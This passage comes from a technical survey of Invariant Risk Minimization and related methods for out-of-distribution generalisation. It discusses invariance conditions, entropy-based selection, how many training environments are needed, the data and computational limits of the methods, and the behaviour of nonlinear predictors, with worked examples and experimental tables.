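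The sum in the second condition measures how much the added features narrow down Y. In the example above, the sum is 1 in every environment, so the condition fails. If the noise in X₂ had variance 3 in one environment, the sum there would be 1/3 and the best weights would become ¾ and ¼, so the pair would no longer satisfy the invariance condition. The second condition is sufficient but not necessary for ruling out the pair. If α and the standard deviation of the noise in X₂ both double in one environment, the sum is still 1, but the best weight on X₂ falls from ½ to ¼, so the pair again fails the invariance condition.

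To estimate the set, Zhang and colleagues compare two explanations for each variable: either it has a single coefficient in the equation for Y, shared by all environments, or it depends on Y, with a separate coefficient for each environment. Variables unrelated to Y cause the same ambiguity as in Patel's theorem, so the method narrows the answer to the true set plus any number of irrelevant variables. A further selection step removes the irrelevant variables.

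### Two invariant predictors with different risks

Feature sets that satisfy the invariance condition do not always give the same prediction. Kamath and colleagues construct a problem in which each of two features satisfies the condition alone, but the pair does not. The label Y is −1 or +1, and the features X₁ and X₂ each take the values −1, 0 and 1. The three values of X₁ are equally common in every environment. X₂ is 0 with probability 1/3 + 2θ and takes each of its other values with probability 1/3 − θ, where θ is a parameter between −1/6 and 1/3.

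In every environment,

E[Y | X₁] = 0.3X₁ and E[Y | X₂] = 0.3X₂.

Since the label is binary, each feature satisfies sufficiency on its own. But the average label given both features depends on θ. When X₁ = X₂ = 1, it is 0.66 at θ = −0.1, 0.60 at θ = 0 and 0.43 at θ = 0.2. Kamath and colleagues prove that an invariant predictor can use at most one of the two features, and that almost any two training environments are enough to establish this.

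IRM therefore chooses between 0.3X₁ and 0.3X₂ by their training risk. With half the squared error as the loss, a predictor 0.3X that matches the average label has risk

½(1 − 0.09·E[X²]).

E[X₁²] is always 2/3, so the risk of 0.3X₁ is always 0.47. E[X₂²] is 2/3 − 2θ, so the risk of 0.3X₂ is 0.47 + 0.09θ.

| θ | Risk of 0.3X₁ | Risk of 0.3X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15 (training) | 0.470 | 0.457 |
| −0.05 (training) | 0.470 | 0.466 |
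| 0.30 (unseen) | 0.470 | 0.497 |

If θ is negative in the training environments, IRM selects X₂. As θ approaches 1/3, X₂ is almost always 0 and the predictor becomes useless, with a risk approaching 0.50, whereas the other predictor's risk never exceeds 0.47. This happens even though the criterion works as intended and the training environments reveal every invariance, because an invariant relation can be informative in training but rarely apply elsewhere.

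The distributions in this example could arise if X₁ were the only cause of Y and X₂ were an effect of both, or if the roles were reversed. In the first case, IRM selects the effect and misses the cause. In the second, it selects the cause but still has the higher out-of-distribution risk. Over a limited set of environments, finding the causes and minimising the worst-case risk can therefore be different goals.

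### Features that determine the label completely

In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) divide problems by how much information the invariant features carry about the label. The features are fully informative if, once they are known, the rest of the input adds no information about the label in any environment. This means that they satisfy predictive sufficiency in every environment. Otherwise, they are partially informative. The digit in Colored MNIST is partially informative because the colour helps to predict the noisy label even when the digit is known.

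Ahuja and colleagues argue that invariant features are fully informative in most datasets with human labels. Someone who labels a picture "cow" looks at the animal, and the background makes no difference. An exception would be a photograph so blurred that the annotator had to guess from the background.

In the simplest fully informative case, the label has no noise. Let X_inv be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y = X_inv. Let X_spu be a copy of X_inv that is correct with probability p, where p varies between environments. X_spu alone fails the invariance test because it matches the label with probability p. A representation that keeps both bits passes the test, however many environments are added, because the average label given both bits equals X_inv for any values of X_spu and p.

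Patel's theorem also implies this, because the copy is an effect of X_inv and not of Y. But the outcome would be the same if the copy were an effect of Y, because Y and X_inv are equal. Without label noise, an effect can satisfy the invariance condition even if its mechanism changes in every environment, as long as the representation also contains features that determine the label. Descendant activation therefore requires label noise as well as changes to the effects.

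A classifier can use the copy and still make no errors, even in an environment where the copy is always wrong. Suppose it computes X_inv + 0.5X_spu and predicts 1 if the total is at least 0.75. It then classifies all four combinations of the bits correctly. But it can fail if the copy takes a value that never occurred in training. With X_inv = 0 and X_spu = 2, the total is 1 and the prediction is wrong. In the cow example, this would be a background colour more intense than any in the training pictures.

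For linear classification with fully informative features that a boundary separates with a margin, Ahuja and colleagues prove the following:

- If the invariant features can take values outside their training range, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error. Several boundaries fit the training data equally well and disagree elsewhere.
- If neither the invariant nor the spurious features leave their training range, both ERM and IRM succeed.
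- If only the spurious features can leave it, neither ERM nor IRM is guaranteed to succeed, because both accept classifiers that use those features.

Linear regression does not have this problem, because fixing a line's slope on one range of values fixes its predictions everywhere.

### Choosing among passing representations by entropy

If several representations satisfy the invariance condition with equal risk, an additional rule could favour the simplest. Ahuja and colleagues use such a rule in IB-IRM, their version of IRM with an information bottleneck. Among invariant predictors whose risk is below a threshold, IB-IRM chooses the one whose output has the lowest entropy.

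In the noiseless example with p = 0.9, a representation with both bits has an entropy of 1.47 bits. Either bit alone has 1 bit, but the copy is wrong 10% of the time. The rule therefore selects X_inv. In practice, Ahuja and colleagues add the variance of the output to the IRMv1 objective:

minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(φ) + λ (IRMv1 penalty in e) + γ Var(φ) ].

They use variance instead of entropy for two reasons. Variance is easier to compute, and limiting it also limits the entropy, because a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any continuous distribution with a given variance.

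A bottleneck without an invariance constraint can select the wrong feature. Suppose the label is the XOR of two invariant bits, flipped with probability q, and a spurious bit copies the label with an error rate that varies between environments but stays below q. The invariant pair has 2 bits of entropy and the spurious bit has 1, so the bottleneck favours the spurious bit, which also gives lower training error. A non-linear representation could reduce the invariant pair to a single bit, but its error would still be higher. IRM's constraint is therefore needed here to exclude the spurious bit.

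Both parts helped in the experiments, though not always together. The figures are test accuracies:

| Dataset | ERM | ERM with bottleneck | IRM | IRM with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, digit partially informative | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Colored MNIST, digit fully informative | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs) | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
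| COCO (everyday objects) | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

The results on the two versions of Colored MNIST largely match the theory. On the photographs, which Ahuja and colleagues classify as fully informative, the bottleneck worked better without the IRM penalty. They suggest that better tuning would eliminate this difference on COCO.

*Conditional Entropy Minimization Principle for Learning Domain Invariant Representation Features* (Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) penalises H(Z | Y), the entropy left in the features once the label is known. Since H(Z | Y) = H(Z) − I(Z; Y), the penalty rewards compression and information about the label equally. It is meant to remove features that are invariant in all training environments but change in later ones.

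Their proof assumes that the learned feature is a mixture, Z = aZ_inv + bZ_sp, of an invariant and a spurious part that are independent given the label. All three have variance 1 given the label, so a² + b² = 1. A known inequality for sums of independent variables then gives

H(Z | Y) ≥ H(Z_inv | Y) + b²[H(Z_sp | Y) − H(Z_inv | Y)].

If the bracket is positive, as Nguyen and colleagues assume, the lowest possible value is H(Z_inv | Y), which requires b = 0. If the bracket is negative, the same argument with the roles exchanged gives a = 0, and the entropy term selects the spurious feature.

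In Colored MNIST, the digit class disagrees with the label 25% of the time, which gives a conditional entropy of 0.81 bits. The colour disagrees 15% of the time on average in training, which gives 0.61 bits. The entropy term therefore favours the colour, and only the invariance penalty works against it. Because the variances of continuous features are fixed, the assumption about their entropy concerns the shape of their distributions. Two Gaussian features would have equal entropy, so the term could not separate them. The theorem also requires an entropy limit equal to H(Z_inv | Y), which the designer would not normally know.

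An entropy term would not help in Kamath and colleagues' example either. The three values of X₁ are equally common, so its entropy is as high as possible. X₂ has lower entropy in every environment except θ = 0, so the entropy term would also favour X₂, the feature IRM selects.

### When IRM minimises the out-of-distribution risk

Toyota and Fukumizu prove that solving IRM, with environment sufficiency as the constraint, does minimise the out-of-distribution risk under certain conditions. The input consists of two blocks of variables, X₁ and X₂. The possible environments are all joint distributions with one fixed P(Y | X₁), so X₂ can depend on X₁ and Y in any way. The theorem for squared error requires that:

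1. a continuous representation that passes in the training environments would pass in all possible environments,
2. the training environments together cover all values of X₁,
3. the representation has more dimensions than X₁,
4. the density of Y given X₁ is continuous.

For classification with cross-entropy, the last condition changes: at every value of X₁, at least two labels must have positive probability.

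The proof first shows that no predictor has a lower worst-case risk than E[Y | X₁]. If we replace X₂ in any environment with random values independent of X₁ and Y, the result is also a possible environment. X₂ doesn't help predict Y there, so no predictor has a lower risk than E[Y | X₁], whose risk is the same as before the replacement.

The second step is to show that every representation that satisfies the condition depends on X₁ alone. Suppose a representation of Colored MNIST distinguished red from green for some digit. One possible environment colours that digit red when the label is 1 and green otherwise, and another does the reverse. When the digit is red, the label is always 1 in the first environment and always 0 in the second, so the representation fails the condition. This argument requires both labels to occur for the same digit. If the digit determined the label, keeping the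 colour would not change the label's distribution, as with the noiseless copy.

IRM therefore searches only among functions of X₁, and E[Y | X₁] has the lowest training risk among them. If the training data cover all values of X₁, this solution is correct everywhere.

This conclusion seems to contradict Patel's theorem, under which variables such as stained fingers pass, but the two results allow different environments. Patel keeps the causal graph fixed, so stained fingers never depend directly on the disease. Toyota and Fukumizu also allow environments in which stained fingers do depend directly on it, and there the larger set fails. Their first condition requires the training data to show this failure. Hospitals that differ only in smoking, asbestos exposure and cough medicine would not meet that condition. Kamath and colleagues' environments would not meet it either, because X₂ alone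 passes in all of them.

Toyota and Fukumizu call the first condition an unsolved problem for all invariance-based methods. Sufficient conditions are known for some linear models, but not for this general setting. They also leave open how large the excess risk can be when the condition fails, and what happens when the invariant features are a complicated function of the input rather than a separate block of variables. In images, for example, no fixed group of pixels contains the shape of a cow.

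### Does IRM recover the causes?

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) states a much broader result. If the data follow a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of its causes and independent noise, and the environments are sufficiently diverse, then any solution to IRM "recovers" a representation that is a sufficient statistic for the causal features. The one-sentence proof relies on earlier work by Arjovsky and colleagues and by Peters and colleagues. An earlier proof in the paper assumes that a feature whose relation to the label never changes must be "invariant and hence causal".

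That assumption is false in general. The noiseless copy is not a cause of the label, yet a representation that includes it satisfies the invariance condition and has zero risk. A representation that combines the cause with a stable effect, such as X₂ in the linear example, also satisfies the condition and has lower risk than the cause alone, so minimising the IRM objective favours including the effect. Non-causal features can also satisfy the condition in training when the inputs reveal the environment.

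Whether any of Fokoué's proposition holds depends on what "sufficiently diverse" means. Fokoué requires the environments to "span the do-distribution", meaning the distributions that interventions can produce, and cites the same work from which Toyota and Fukumizu take their set of possible environments. If this means that the training environments rule out everything that the full set of possible environments would, stable effects are no longer a problem. If Toyota and Fukumizu's other conditions also hold, IRM's predictor is then the average label given the causes. For classification, those conditions include label noise, which Fokoué's proposition does not mention.

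Even when IRM recovers the right prediction, it does not necessarily recover the causes. Suppose the probability of a disease depends only on the sum of two exposures. A representation that keeps only the sum satisfies the invariance condition and has the lowest possible risk, but it cannot show which exposure a patient had.

Fokoué gives the example of a pneumonia detector trained on chest X-rays from several hospitals, where IRM is meant to identify anatomical features as causal. But the signs of pneumonia on an X-ray are effects of the disease, so a method that kept only the causes of pneumonia would discard them, along with most of what a radiologist looks for.

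## How many environments are needed and how much they must differ

Toyota and Fukumizu's theorem assumes that a representation that passes the invariance test in the training environments would also pass in every other environment. For linear models, we can calculate how many training environments are enough to make this true. Most results need more environments than there are spurious dimensions, and those that need fewer make stronger assumptions about how the environments differ.

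### The guarantee for linear regression

Arjovsky and colleagues consider a hidden vector Z₁ that determines the label through Y = b·Z₁ + ε, where the noise ε has mean 0 and is independent of Z₁. A second hidden vector Z₂ may depend on Z₁ and ε in any way, and this dependence may differ between environments. The model receives only X, a d-dimensional fixed linear mixture of Z₁ and Z₂ from which a linear map can recover Z₁. The representation Φ is a linear map of rank r, so it outputs r linearly independent features.

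The theorem requires at least d − r + d/r training environments in "linear general position". Any rank-r representation that satisfies IRM's constraint in all of them then satisfies it in every possible environment.

To see why, let b* be the weights on X that reproduce b·Z₁, and let u be the difference between a candidate predictor's weights and b*. For each environment e, define

qₑ = E[XXᵀ]u − E[Xε].

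1. If the candidate satisfies IRM's constraint, the normal equations give Φqₑ = 0 in every training environment.
2. The vectors that Φ maps to zero form a space of d − r dimensions, so every qₑ lies in that space.
3. General position means that for any non-zero u, the vectors qₑ span more than d − r dimensions. So u is zero, and the candidate predicts b·Z₁.

The number of environments needed comes from comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns. Requiring m vectors in d dimensions to lie in a subspace of d − r dimensions imposes r(m − d + r) equations, and the unknowns are the d entries of u. Once m exceeds d − r + d/r, there are more equations than unknowns, and randomly chosen environments almost never allow a non-zero u.

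In a problem with 4 invariant and 16 spurious dimensions, d is 20 and a representation that keeps exactly the invariant features has rank 4, so the formula gives 16 + 5 = 21 environments. The definition of general position requires more than this number, which would make it 22. The formula gives 12 environments for a representation of rank 10 and 39 for one of rank 1.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* objects that IRM's objective does not determine the rank of the solution, so the theorem does not establish how the minimiser behaves. The required number of environments also becomes very large when the input has many more dimensions than the hidden features. If the same 20 features generated images of 1,000 pixels, the formula would give 1,246. Even that many would not be enough, nor would any other number, because the vectors qₑ would all lie in a 20-dimensional space and the theorem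 needs them to span more than 996 dimensions.

Arjovsky and colleagues call their count pessimistic. They simulated problems with ten causal and ten non-causal features and only three training environments, although the formula with r = 10 requires 12. IRM still estimated the weights more accurately than ERM in every variant, usually by orders of magnitude.

### How a spurious predictor wins when environments are few

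*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* gives a sharper count of the environments needed for classification. Its setting resembles the linear-Gaussian model Wald and colleagues used to study calibration. The spurious features have class means ±μₑ and variance σₑ² in every direction, and both μₑ and σₑ may change with the environment. The input is a linear mixture of all the features.

According to the theorem, if the number of environments E exceeds the number of spurious dimensions d_s, a linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint with a non-zero head uses no spurious features. If E ≤ d_s and the mean vectors μₑ are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint while using d_s + 1 − E spurious dimensions. This representation has a lower risk than the best invariant predictor, so it does better on IRM's objective. With 4 environments and 16 spurious dimensions,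 a representation can use 13 spurious dimensions and still satisfy the constraint.

As with calibration, a combination of spurious features with class means ±m and variance v passes if m/v is the same in every environment. Each environment adds one equation for the weights to satisfy, and a combination of 16 features has 16 weights to adjust.

Suppose there are two spurious features, each with variance 1. Their class means are ±(2, 1) in one environment and ±(1, 2) in the other. Neither feature alone passes the invariance test, but their average does because it has class means ±1.5 and variance 0.5 in both environments. With equally common classes, the average is 98% accurate, while an invariant feature with class means ±1 and variance 1 is 84% accurate. IRM would combine the average with the invariant feature and reach 99%. If the class means of the spurious features later became ∓(1, 1),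 the combined predictor's accuracy would fall to 20%. A third training environment where the spurious features had class means ±(1, 1) would have ruled this predictor out.

A predictor that passes can do better than the invariant one even if it uses only spurious features, as the 98% result shows. The paper proves that this happens whenever the surviving combination of spurious features separates the classes better than the invariant features do. In its toy calculations, such predictors persisted until the number of environments reached around the number of spurious dimensions minus the number of invariant ones, which would be 12 in the problem with 4 invariant and 16 spurious dimensions.

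The paper also states that IRM's minimiser is the best invariant predictor if and only if the environments outnumber the spurious dimensions. This threshold is one too low when the spurious variances differ between environments. With one spurious feature and two environments, the calibrated score described earlier also satisfies IRM's constraint, and such a score still exists after small changes to the means and variances. Wald and colleagues' calibration theorem excludes such cases by requiring d_s + 2 environments for this kind of noise.

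### Four counts for the same problem

Zhou and colleagues obtain a similar count for environment sufficiency in a regression problem. The label depends on k invariant features, and the spurious features are effects of the label:

X_sp = μₑY + noise.

The vector μₑ holds one coefficient for each of the d − k spurious features, and only these coefficients change between environments. A combination p·X_sp has the coefficient p·μₑ. It passes the invariance test if p·μₑ is the same in every environment, that is, if p is orthogonal to every difference μₑ − μₑ′. To rule out all such combinations, the differences must span all d − k spurious dimensions. E environments give at most E − 1 linearly independent differences, so spanning these dimensions takes at least d − k + 1 environments.

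| Result | Formula | With 4 invariant and 16 spurious dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| IRM, linear regression | d − r + d/r | 21 |
| IRM, linear classification | d_s + 1 | 17 |
| Calibration, linear classification | d_s + 2 | 18 |
| Sufficiency, spurious effects of the label | d − k + 1 | 17 |

Zhou and colleagues present their condition as sufficient, and note that fewer environments may be enough if the spurious variation has more structure. In this model, the condition is also necessary when all linear combinations of the features are considered, because a combination with the same coefficient in every environment is a stable effect of the label, which no invariance test can reject.

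### Results that need fewer environments

The spurious dimensions may all change in a way that a method can exploit. Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, use the Gaussian classification model above and remove the spurious directions before training. Their method ISR-Mean works as follows:

1. Average the inputs with label +1 in each environment. The average is the sum of an invariant part, which is the same everywhere, and a spurious part, which depends on μₑ.
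2. Subtract the averages of different environments from one another. The invariant part cancels, so the differences lie entirely in spurious directions.
3. Remove the directions that these differences span, and train an ordinary linear classifier on what is left.

This takes 17 environments in the 4-and-16 problem, but it avoids IRM's difficult optimisation. ISR-Cov applies the same idea to covariance matrices and needs only two environments. If A and B are the matrices that mix the invariant and spurious features into the input, the covariance among inputs with label +1 is σ_c²AAᵀ + σₑ²BBᵀ, where σ_c² is the invariant features' variance. Subtracting one environment's covariance matrix from the other's leaves a multiple of BBᵀ, which gives all the spurious directions at once. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) introduced both methods and notes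 that any method needs at least two environments.

ISR-Cov depends on the variance changing between environments in every spurious direction. If it changed in only 10 of the 16, ISR-Cov would wrongly keep the other 6 as invariant features. When the variances in two environments are close, sampling noise can also hide the difference. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest combining the results from several pairs of environments.

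Having more classes also reduces the number of environments needed, because each class has its own averages to compare. With k classes and d spurious dimensions, ISR-Multiclass needs d/k + 1 environments, with d/k rounded up. For 16 spurious dimensions, that is three environments with ten classes. The formula gives nine with two classes, but the binary model needs 17 because its two class means are mirror images, so the second class adds no information. The regression version also needs 17, and assumes that the invariant features determine the label without noise.

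*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) allows the spurious covariances to have almost any shape, as long as each contains an independent random component. Its algorithm divides the environments into small groups and uses one group per round. Each round finds the largest set of feature directions whose covariance, given the label, matches across the group, and discards the rest. A spurious direction that happens to match in one group is unlikely to match in the next. With high probability, each round at least halves the number of spurious dimensions, so 16 would fall to at most 8 after one round and 4 after two. The number of environments needed therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of spurious dimensions, although the theorem does not specify the constants.

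Chen and colleagues prove that, even with the random component, a purely spurious feature can satisfy IRM's constraint when there are no more environments than spurious dimensions and the mean vectors are independent. In their simulation with 3 invariant and 32 spurious dimensions, iterative matching had the highest test accuracy when there were between 3 and 15 environments. For an image task with neural networks, they tested a related method that also trains on the labels, because matching features without the labels would not have produced informative features. They also mention an algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments in their model, but call it extremely brittle.

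All these classification methods assume that the invariant features satisfy class-conditional matching. If smoking rates differed between hospitals, smokers would make up different shares of the patients with the disease, and the methods would discard smoking as spurious.

### Identifying a causal graph from three distributions

In *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, Montagna and Locatello (2026) prove that when the causal variables are observed directly, a base environment and two auxiliary ones are enough to identify the whole causal graph, even if the relations between the variables are non-linear. The number of environments needed does not grow with the number of variables.

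The argument is easiest to follow with two variables, where X₁ causes X₂ and each has its own independent noise. For each auxiliary environment, differentiating the log ratio of the base density to that environment's density with respect to X₂ gives a product of two factors. One comes from the causal mechanism, which is the same in every environment, and the other depends only on the noise in X₂. Dividing the product for one auxiliary environment by the product for the other cancels the mechanism's factor. The resulting ratio depends only on the noise in X₂, so it is independent of X₁. The corresponding ratio for X₁ is not independent of X₂, and this asymmetry gives the direction of causation.

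The theorem assumes that the noise can be recovered from the observed variables and that there are no hidden common causes. It also assumes faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only when the graph implies it. Finally, the distribution of every noise term, including the label's, must change between environments. When the label's noise changes, the label's distribution given its direct causes changes too. The environments this theorem needs to identify the graph therefore violate sufficiency, even for the direct causes. The theorem also does not cover images, where the causal variables are unobserved.

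Change over time can also make up for a lack of diversity among environments. *Sample Complexity of Causal Identification with Temporal Heterogeneity* (Rathod, Belsare and colleagues, 2026) studies linear causal graphs in data that change over time. If the environments reveal only r of d directions at any one time step, methods based on variances and covariances need at least d/r time steps, which is five for 20 variables and r = 4. Heavy-tailed noise does not change this minimum, but it increases the number of samples needed, fourfold for Student's t noise with five degrees of freedom.

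### From training environments to unseen ones

The linear theorems assume that unseen environments follow the same equations as the training ones. To find a replacement for this assumption, Kamath and colleagues describe a family of environments by a parameter θ, such as how reliably colour predicts the label in Colored MNIST. They ask when the predictors that are invariant at the training values of θ are exactly those invariant at all values.

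Without restrictions on the family of environments, invariance across the training environments does not guarantee invariance across the rest, because the family could always include an unrelated environment. Requiring continuity, so that a small change in θ changes the probabilities only slightly, is still not enough. Kamath and colleagues prove that invariance can fail to carry over even when θ ranges from 0 to 1 and training includes every value below ¼. For example, the colour could agree with the label 80% of the time for all θ up to ¼, and less and less often after that. Colour would then be invariant across infinitely many training environments but not across the whole family.

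Requiring the probabilities to be analytic functions of θ is a stronger condition that excludes this example. A function is analytic if, around every point, a convergent power series gives its values. An analytic function that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere, so the colour's reliability could not stay flat and then start to fall. If the inputs and labels take finitely many values and the probability of each combination is analytic in θ, almost any two training environments are enough for ideal IRM to find exactly the predictors that are invariant over the whole family.

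The qualifier "almost" is needed because some pairs of environments fail. If colour matched the label with probability 0.5 + 0.4 sin θ, for example, θ = 30° and θ = 150° would both give 70%, and colour would pass the test. Such coincidences have probability zero if θ is chosen at random from a continuous range.

Two environments are enough here because a finite set of inputs allows only finitely many representations, whereas the linear results need 17 environments for 16 spurious dimensions. A representation of four possible inputs can only group them, which can be done in 15 ways. Each grouping that is not invariant over the whole family of environments fails to be invariant for almost every pair, so almost every pair excludes all such groupings. A linear model has infinitely many possible directions, and one of them may be invariant across the training environments but not across the whole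 family. For infinite input spaces, and for IRMv1's weaker condition, Kamath and colleagues' proof requires training environments that cover a whole range of θ.

No finite set of training environments can confirm that a family is analytic. The theorem also does not require the environments to differ by much. Two environments in which colour is 80% and 80.1% reliable would satisfy it, but telling them apart would take a very large amount of data.

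### Measuring diversity and the data it saves

Zhou and colleagues measure the diversity of environments with a separation parameter γ. For each spurious feature, they find its average given the invariant features in each environment, then subtract the lowest average from the highest. They take the largest of these differences across the spurious features, square it, average over the values of the invariant features, and take the square root. In their model of spurious effects, γ is the largest change in any coefficient in μₑ between environments.

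Because γ records only the largest change, it can be high while most spurious features stay stable. If one coefficient out of 16 changes by 1 and the others do not change, γ is 1, but the other 15 features still pass. Zhou and colleagues therefore also use an environment-difference matrix:

F = Σ (μₑ − μₑ′)(μₑ − μₑ′)ᵀ, summed over all pairs of environments.

The smallest eigenvalue of F measures how much the coefficients vary across environments in the direction where they vary least. If two spurious features have coefficients (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) in three environments, the eigenvalues of F are 1 and 3. Changing the last environment to (0, 0.1) leaves γ at 1 but reduces the smaller eigenvalue to 0.015.

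If the smallest eigenvalue is at least a fixed multiple of γ², the number of examples needed in each environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (|E|γ²),

where |E| is the number of environments. The term k(d − k) is the number of parameters that it takes to specify a k-dimensional subspace, which is 64 in the 4-and-16 problem. Well below this sample size, no estimator can reliably find the invariant subspace. Above it, some estimator has an expected squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/(n|E|γ²), where n is the number of examples per environment. Zhou and colleagues call this a phase transition, although the error above the threshold falls gradually.

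Halving γ quadruples the number of examples needed. Adding environments reduces the number needed in each one but not the total, unless the new environments also increase diversity. In general, the number of examples needed depends on the smallest eigenvalue of F. In the two-feature example, reducing this eigenvalue from 1 to 0.015 would increase the number needed about 67-fold.

The theorem assumes that the violation of invariance grows at least with the square of the distance from the true subspace, at a rate that depends on the diversity of the environments. The result relies heavily on this assumption, because it makes nearby wrong subspaces distinguishable from the true one.

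A simulation by Zhang and colleagues illustrates the difference between adding more environments and adding more diverse ones. They added five environments one at a time, with the second identical to the first. Their Bayesian method recovered the invariant features more often once they added the third environment, which differed from the first two. Adding the identical environment may have helped a little, which they attribute partly to the method's prior. With two or three invariant features and large samples, the method could sometimes recover the features even from identical environments, so it must also get information from its other modelling assumptions.

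### When finding the features is computationally hard

Zhou and colleagues base their hardness result on a simpler prediction problem, in which a label Y depends on a vector of inputs Z only through one hidden direction v that involves few of the inputs. An exhaustive search can find v from a polynomial number of samples, because v maximises a score that can be estimated from the data. However, they assume that no polynomial-time algorithm can find even a direction that overlaps substantially with v.

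They then create two or more environments with the same distribution of Z and Y, and add one spurious feature:

W = μₑY + noise,

where μₑ differs between environments. The invariant predictive direction is v, with no weight on W. Any fast algorithm that recovered this direction would also find v and contradict the assumption.

The spurious feature W is easy to find in this construction because its covariance with the label differs between environments, while that of every input in Z stays the same. The hard part is finding v within Z, which would be just as hard with a single environment and no spurious feature. The theorem therefore shows that invariant learning can be hard because it includes an ordinary but hard prediction problem, not that separating invariant features from spurious ones is hard.

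The hardness assumption is also unproven. Zhou and colleagues motivate it with the planted clique problem, which involves finding a hidden group of mutually connected nodes in a random graph, but they do not derive it from that problem. They also point out that v is easy to estimate from the sample covariance in the simplest model of this type, where the covariance between Z and Y is proportional to v.

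*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that invariance itself can make the problem computationally hard. With only two environments, deciding whether a linear problem has a non-trivial invariant prediction is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it in general unless P = NP. The problem remains NP-hard, under randomised reductions, even when the data identify the target. This result is a stronger basis for claiming hardness than Zhou and colleagues' assumption, but it also concerns worst cases.

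Zhou and colleagues list several conditions that make recovery easier. For example, if each spurious feature's correlation with the label varies noticeably across environments, while the invariant features' correlations stay stable, one can check the features one at a time. The number of examples needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Recovery can also be easier when the invariant subspace involves few features, or when a matrix that compares the environments separates invariant directions from spurious ones.

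### Do the experiments isolate diversity?

Zhou and colleagues' synthetic experiments use 4 environments and 20 features, 4 of which are invariant. The differences between 4 environments span at most 3 of the 16 spurious directions, so the full-rank condition on F fails, and meeting it would require 17 environments. The methods can still succeed because the task is to choose 4 of the 20 original features. They can detect a spurious feature if its own coefficient changes, and combinations of features do not matter.

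They measured the share of the true invariant features among those selected, changing one factor at a time:

| Factor changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity γ, from 0.1 to 0.6 | 20% | 100% |
| Sample size, from 200 to 2,000 | 70% | 100% |
| Number of invariant features, from 8 to 3 | 73% | 100% |
| Signal-to-noise ratio, from 1 to 10 | 75% | 93% |

Diversity had the largest effect. At γ = 0.1, the method did no better than choosing 4 of the 20 features at random, which would give 20% on average. In another comparison, exhaustive search matched the accuracy of the best polynomial-time method with up to 27 times fewer samples. Exhaustive search is quick here because there are only 4,845 possible sets of 4 features, so this experiment shows a difference in the data needed, not a practical limit on computing.

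The benchmark results are harder to interpret. Besides Colored MNIST, Zhou and colleagues used CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is the person's sex, and Waterbirds, where the task is to classify birds and the spurious feature is the background. GroupDRO is a method that minimises the loss of the worst-performing group. The table gives the accuracy for the worst group at low and high diversity:

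| Dataset | ERM (low; high) | IRM (low; high) | GroupDRO (low; high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 54%; 76% | 61%; 84% | not reported |
| CelebA | 76%; 89% | 82%; 90% | 85%; 91% |
| Waterbirds | 68%; 84% | 74%; 86% | 79%; 87% |

Every method improved with the high-diversity data, including ERM, which does not use the environment labels. This suggests that the spurious correlation was also weaker in that data. On CelebA and Waterbirds, the shared spurious bias was 0.9 in the low-diversity setting and 0 in the high-diversity setting, a change that would help any method. If diversity helped IRM in particular, we would expect its lead over ERM to grow, but it shrank from 6 points to 1 on CelebA and from 6 to 2 on Waterbirds.

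On Colored MNIST, γ is the difference between the training environments in how often the colour disagrees with the label. In the high-diversity setting, γ is 0.8. With two environments of equal size, the colour would then disagree with the label in 40% to 60% of the pooled data, so it would barely help even ERM predict the label. IRM's lead in this setting was 8 points. In the low-diversity setting, γ is 0, so comparing the environments gives no information about which feature is spurious. IRM's 7-point lead there must have another cause, perhaps a regularising effect of the penalty.

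The labels in this version of Colored MNIST must also contain much less noise than in the original, where a model that ignores colour is at most 75% accurate. With γ = 0.4 and 2,000 training examples, a model trained on greyscale images reached 93% accuracy outside the training distribution, compared with 91% for IRM and 90% for ERM. With 500 examples, the accuracies were 82%, 72% and 69%, respectively. Zhou and colleagues warn that the greyscale model receives a different input, so its lead over IRM shows that invariant features are hard to find from limited data but does not prove a computational barrier.

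They suggest training a model with ERM and measuring the range of each feature's correlation with the label across environments. The median range estimates diversity. If it is low, they recommend collecting more varied environments before more examples from similar ones. The median can miss a few strongly varying spurious features among many stable ones, and their analysis assumes that at least half of the spurious features vary substantially. The features also have to come from ERM. During IRM training on Colored MNIST, the estimate fell from 0.040 to 0.011 while worst-group accuracy rose from 71% to 84%, as one would expect if the network was discarding colour.

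## Nonlinear networks, finite data and optimisation

Results on how many environments linear models need do not carry over to neural networks, because a network can follow one rule in one part of the input space and another rule elsewhere. Networks also learn from finite samples, and gradient descent may not find the solution. Any of these problems can prevent a network from recovering the intended features, even when the environments are diverse enough for the ideal criterion to recover them.

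### A predictor that is invariant only near the training data

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* constructs a predictor that almost satisfies IRM's constraint but fails in new environments. The setting is the Gaussian classification model from the linear theorem, but the input may now be any one-to-one function of the invariant and spurious features, however complicated. With d_s spurious features of variance 1, the construction works as follows:

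1. For each training environment, draw a ball around μₑ, the centre of the positive examples' spurious features, and another around −μₑ for the negative examples. Each ball has radius √(k·d_s), for some k greater than 1.
2. If an example's spurious features lie inside any ball, Φ outputs the invariant features and sets the spurious ones to 0.
3. If they lie outside every ball, Φ outputs all the features unchanged.
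4. The head uses the weights that ERM would give to these features.

The model therefore matches the best invariant predictor inside the balls and the ERM predictor outside them.

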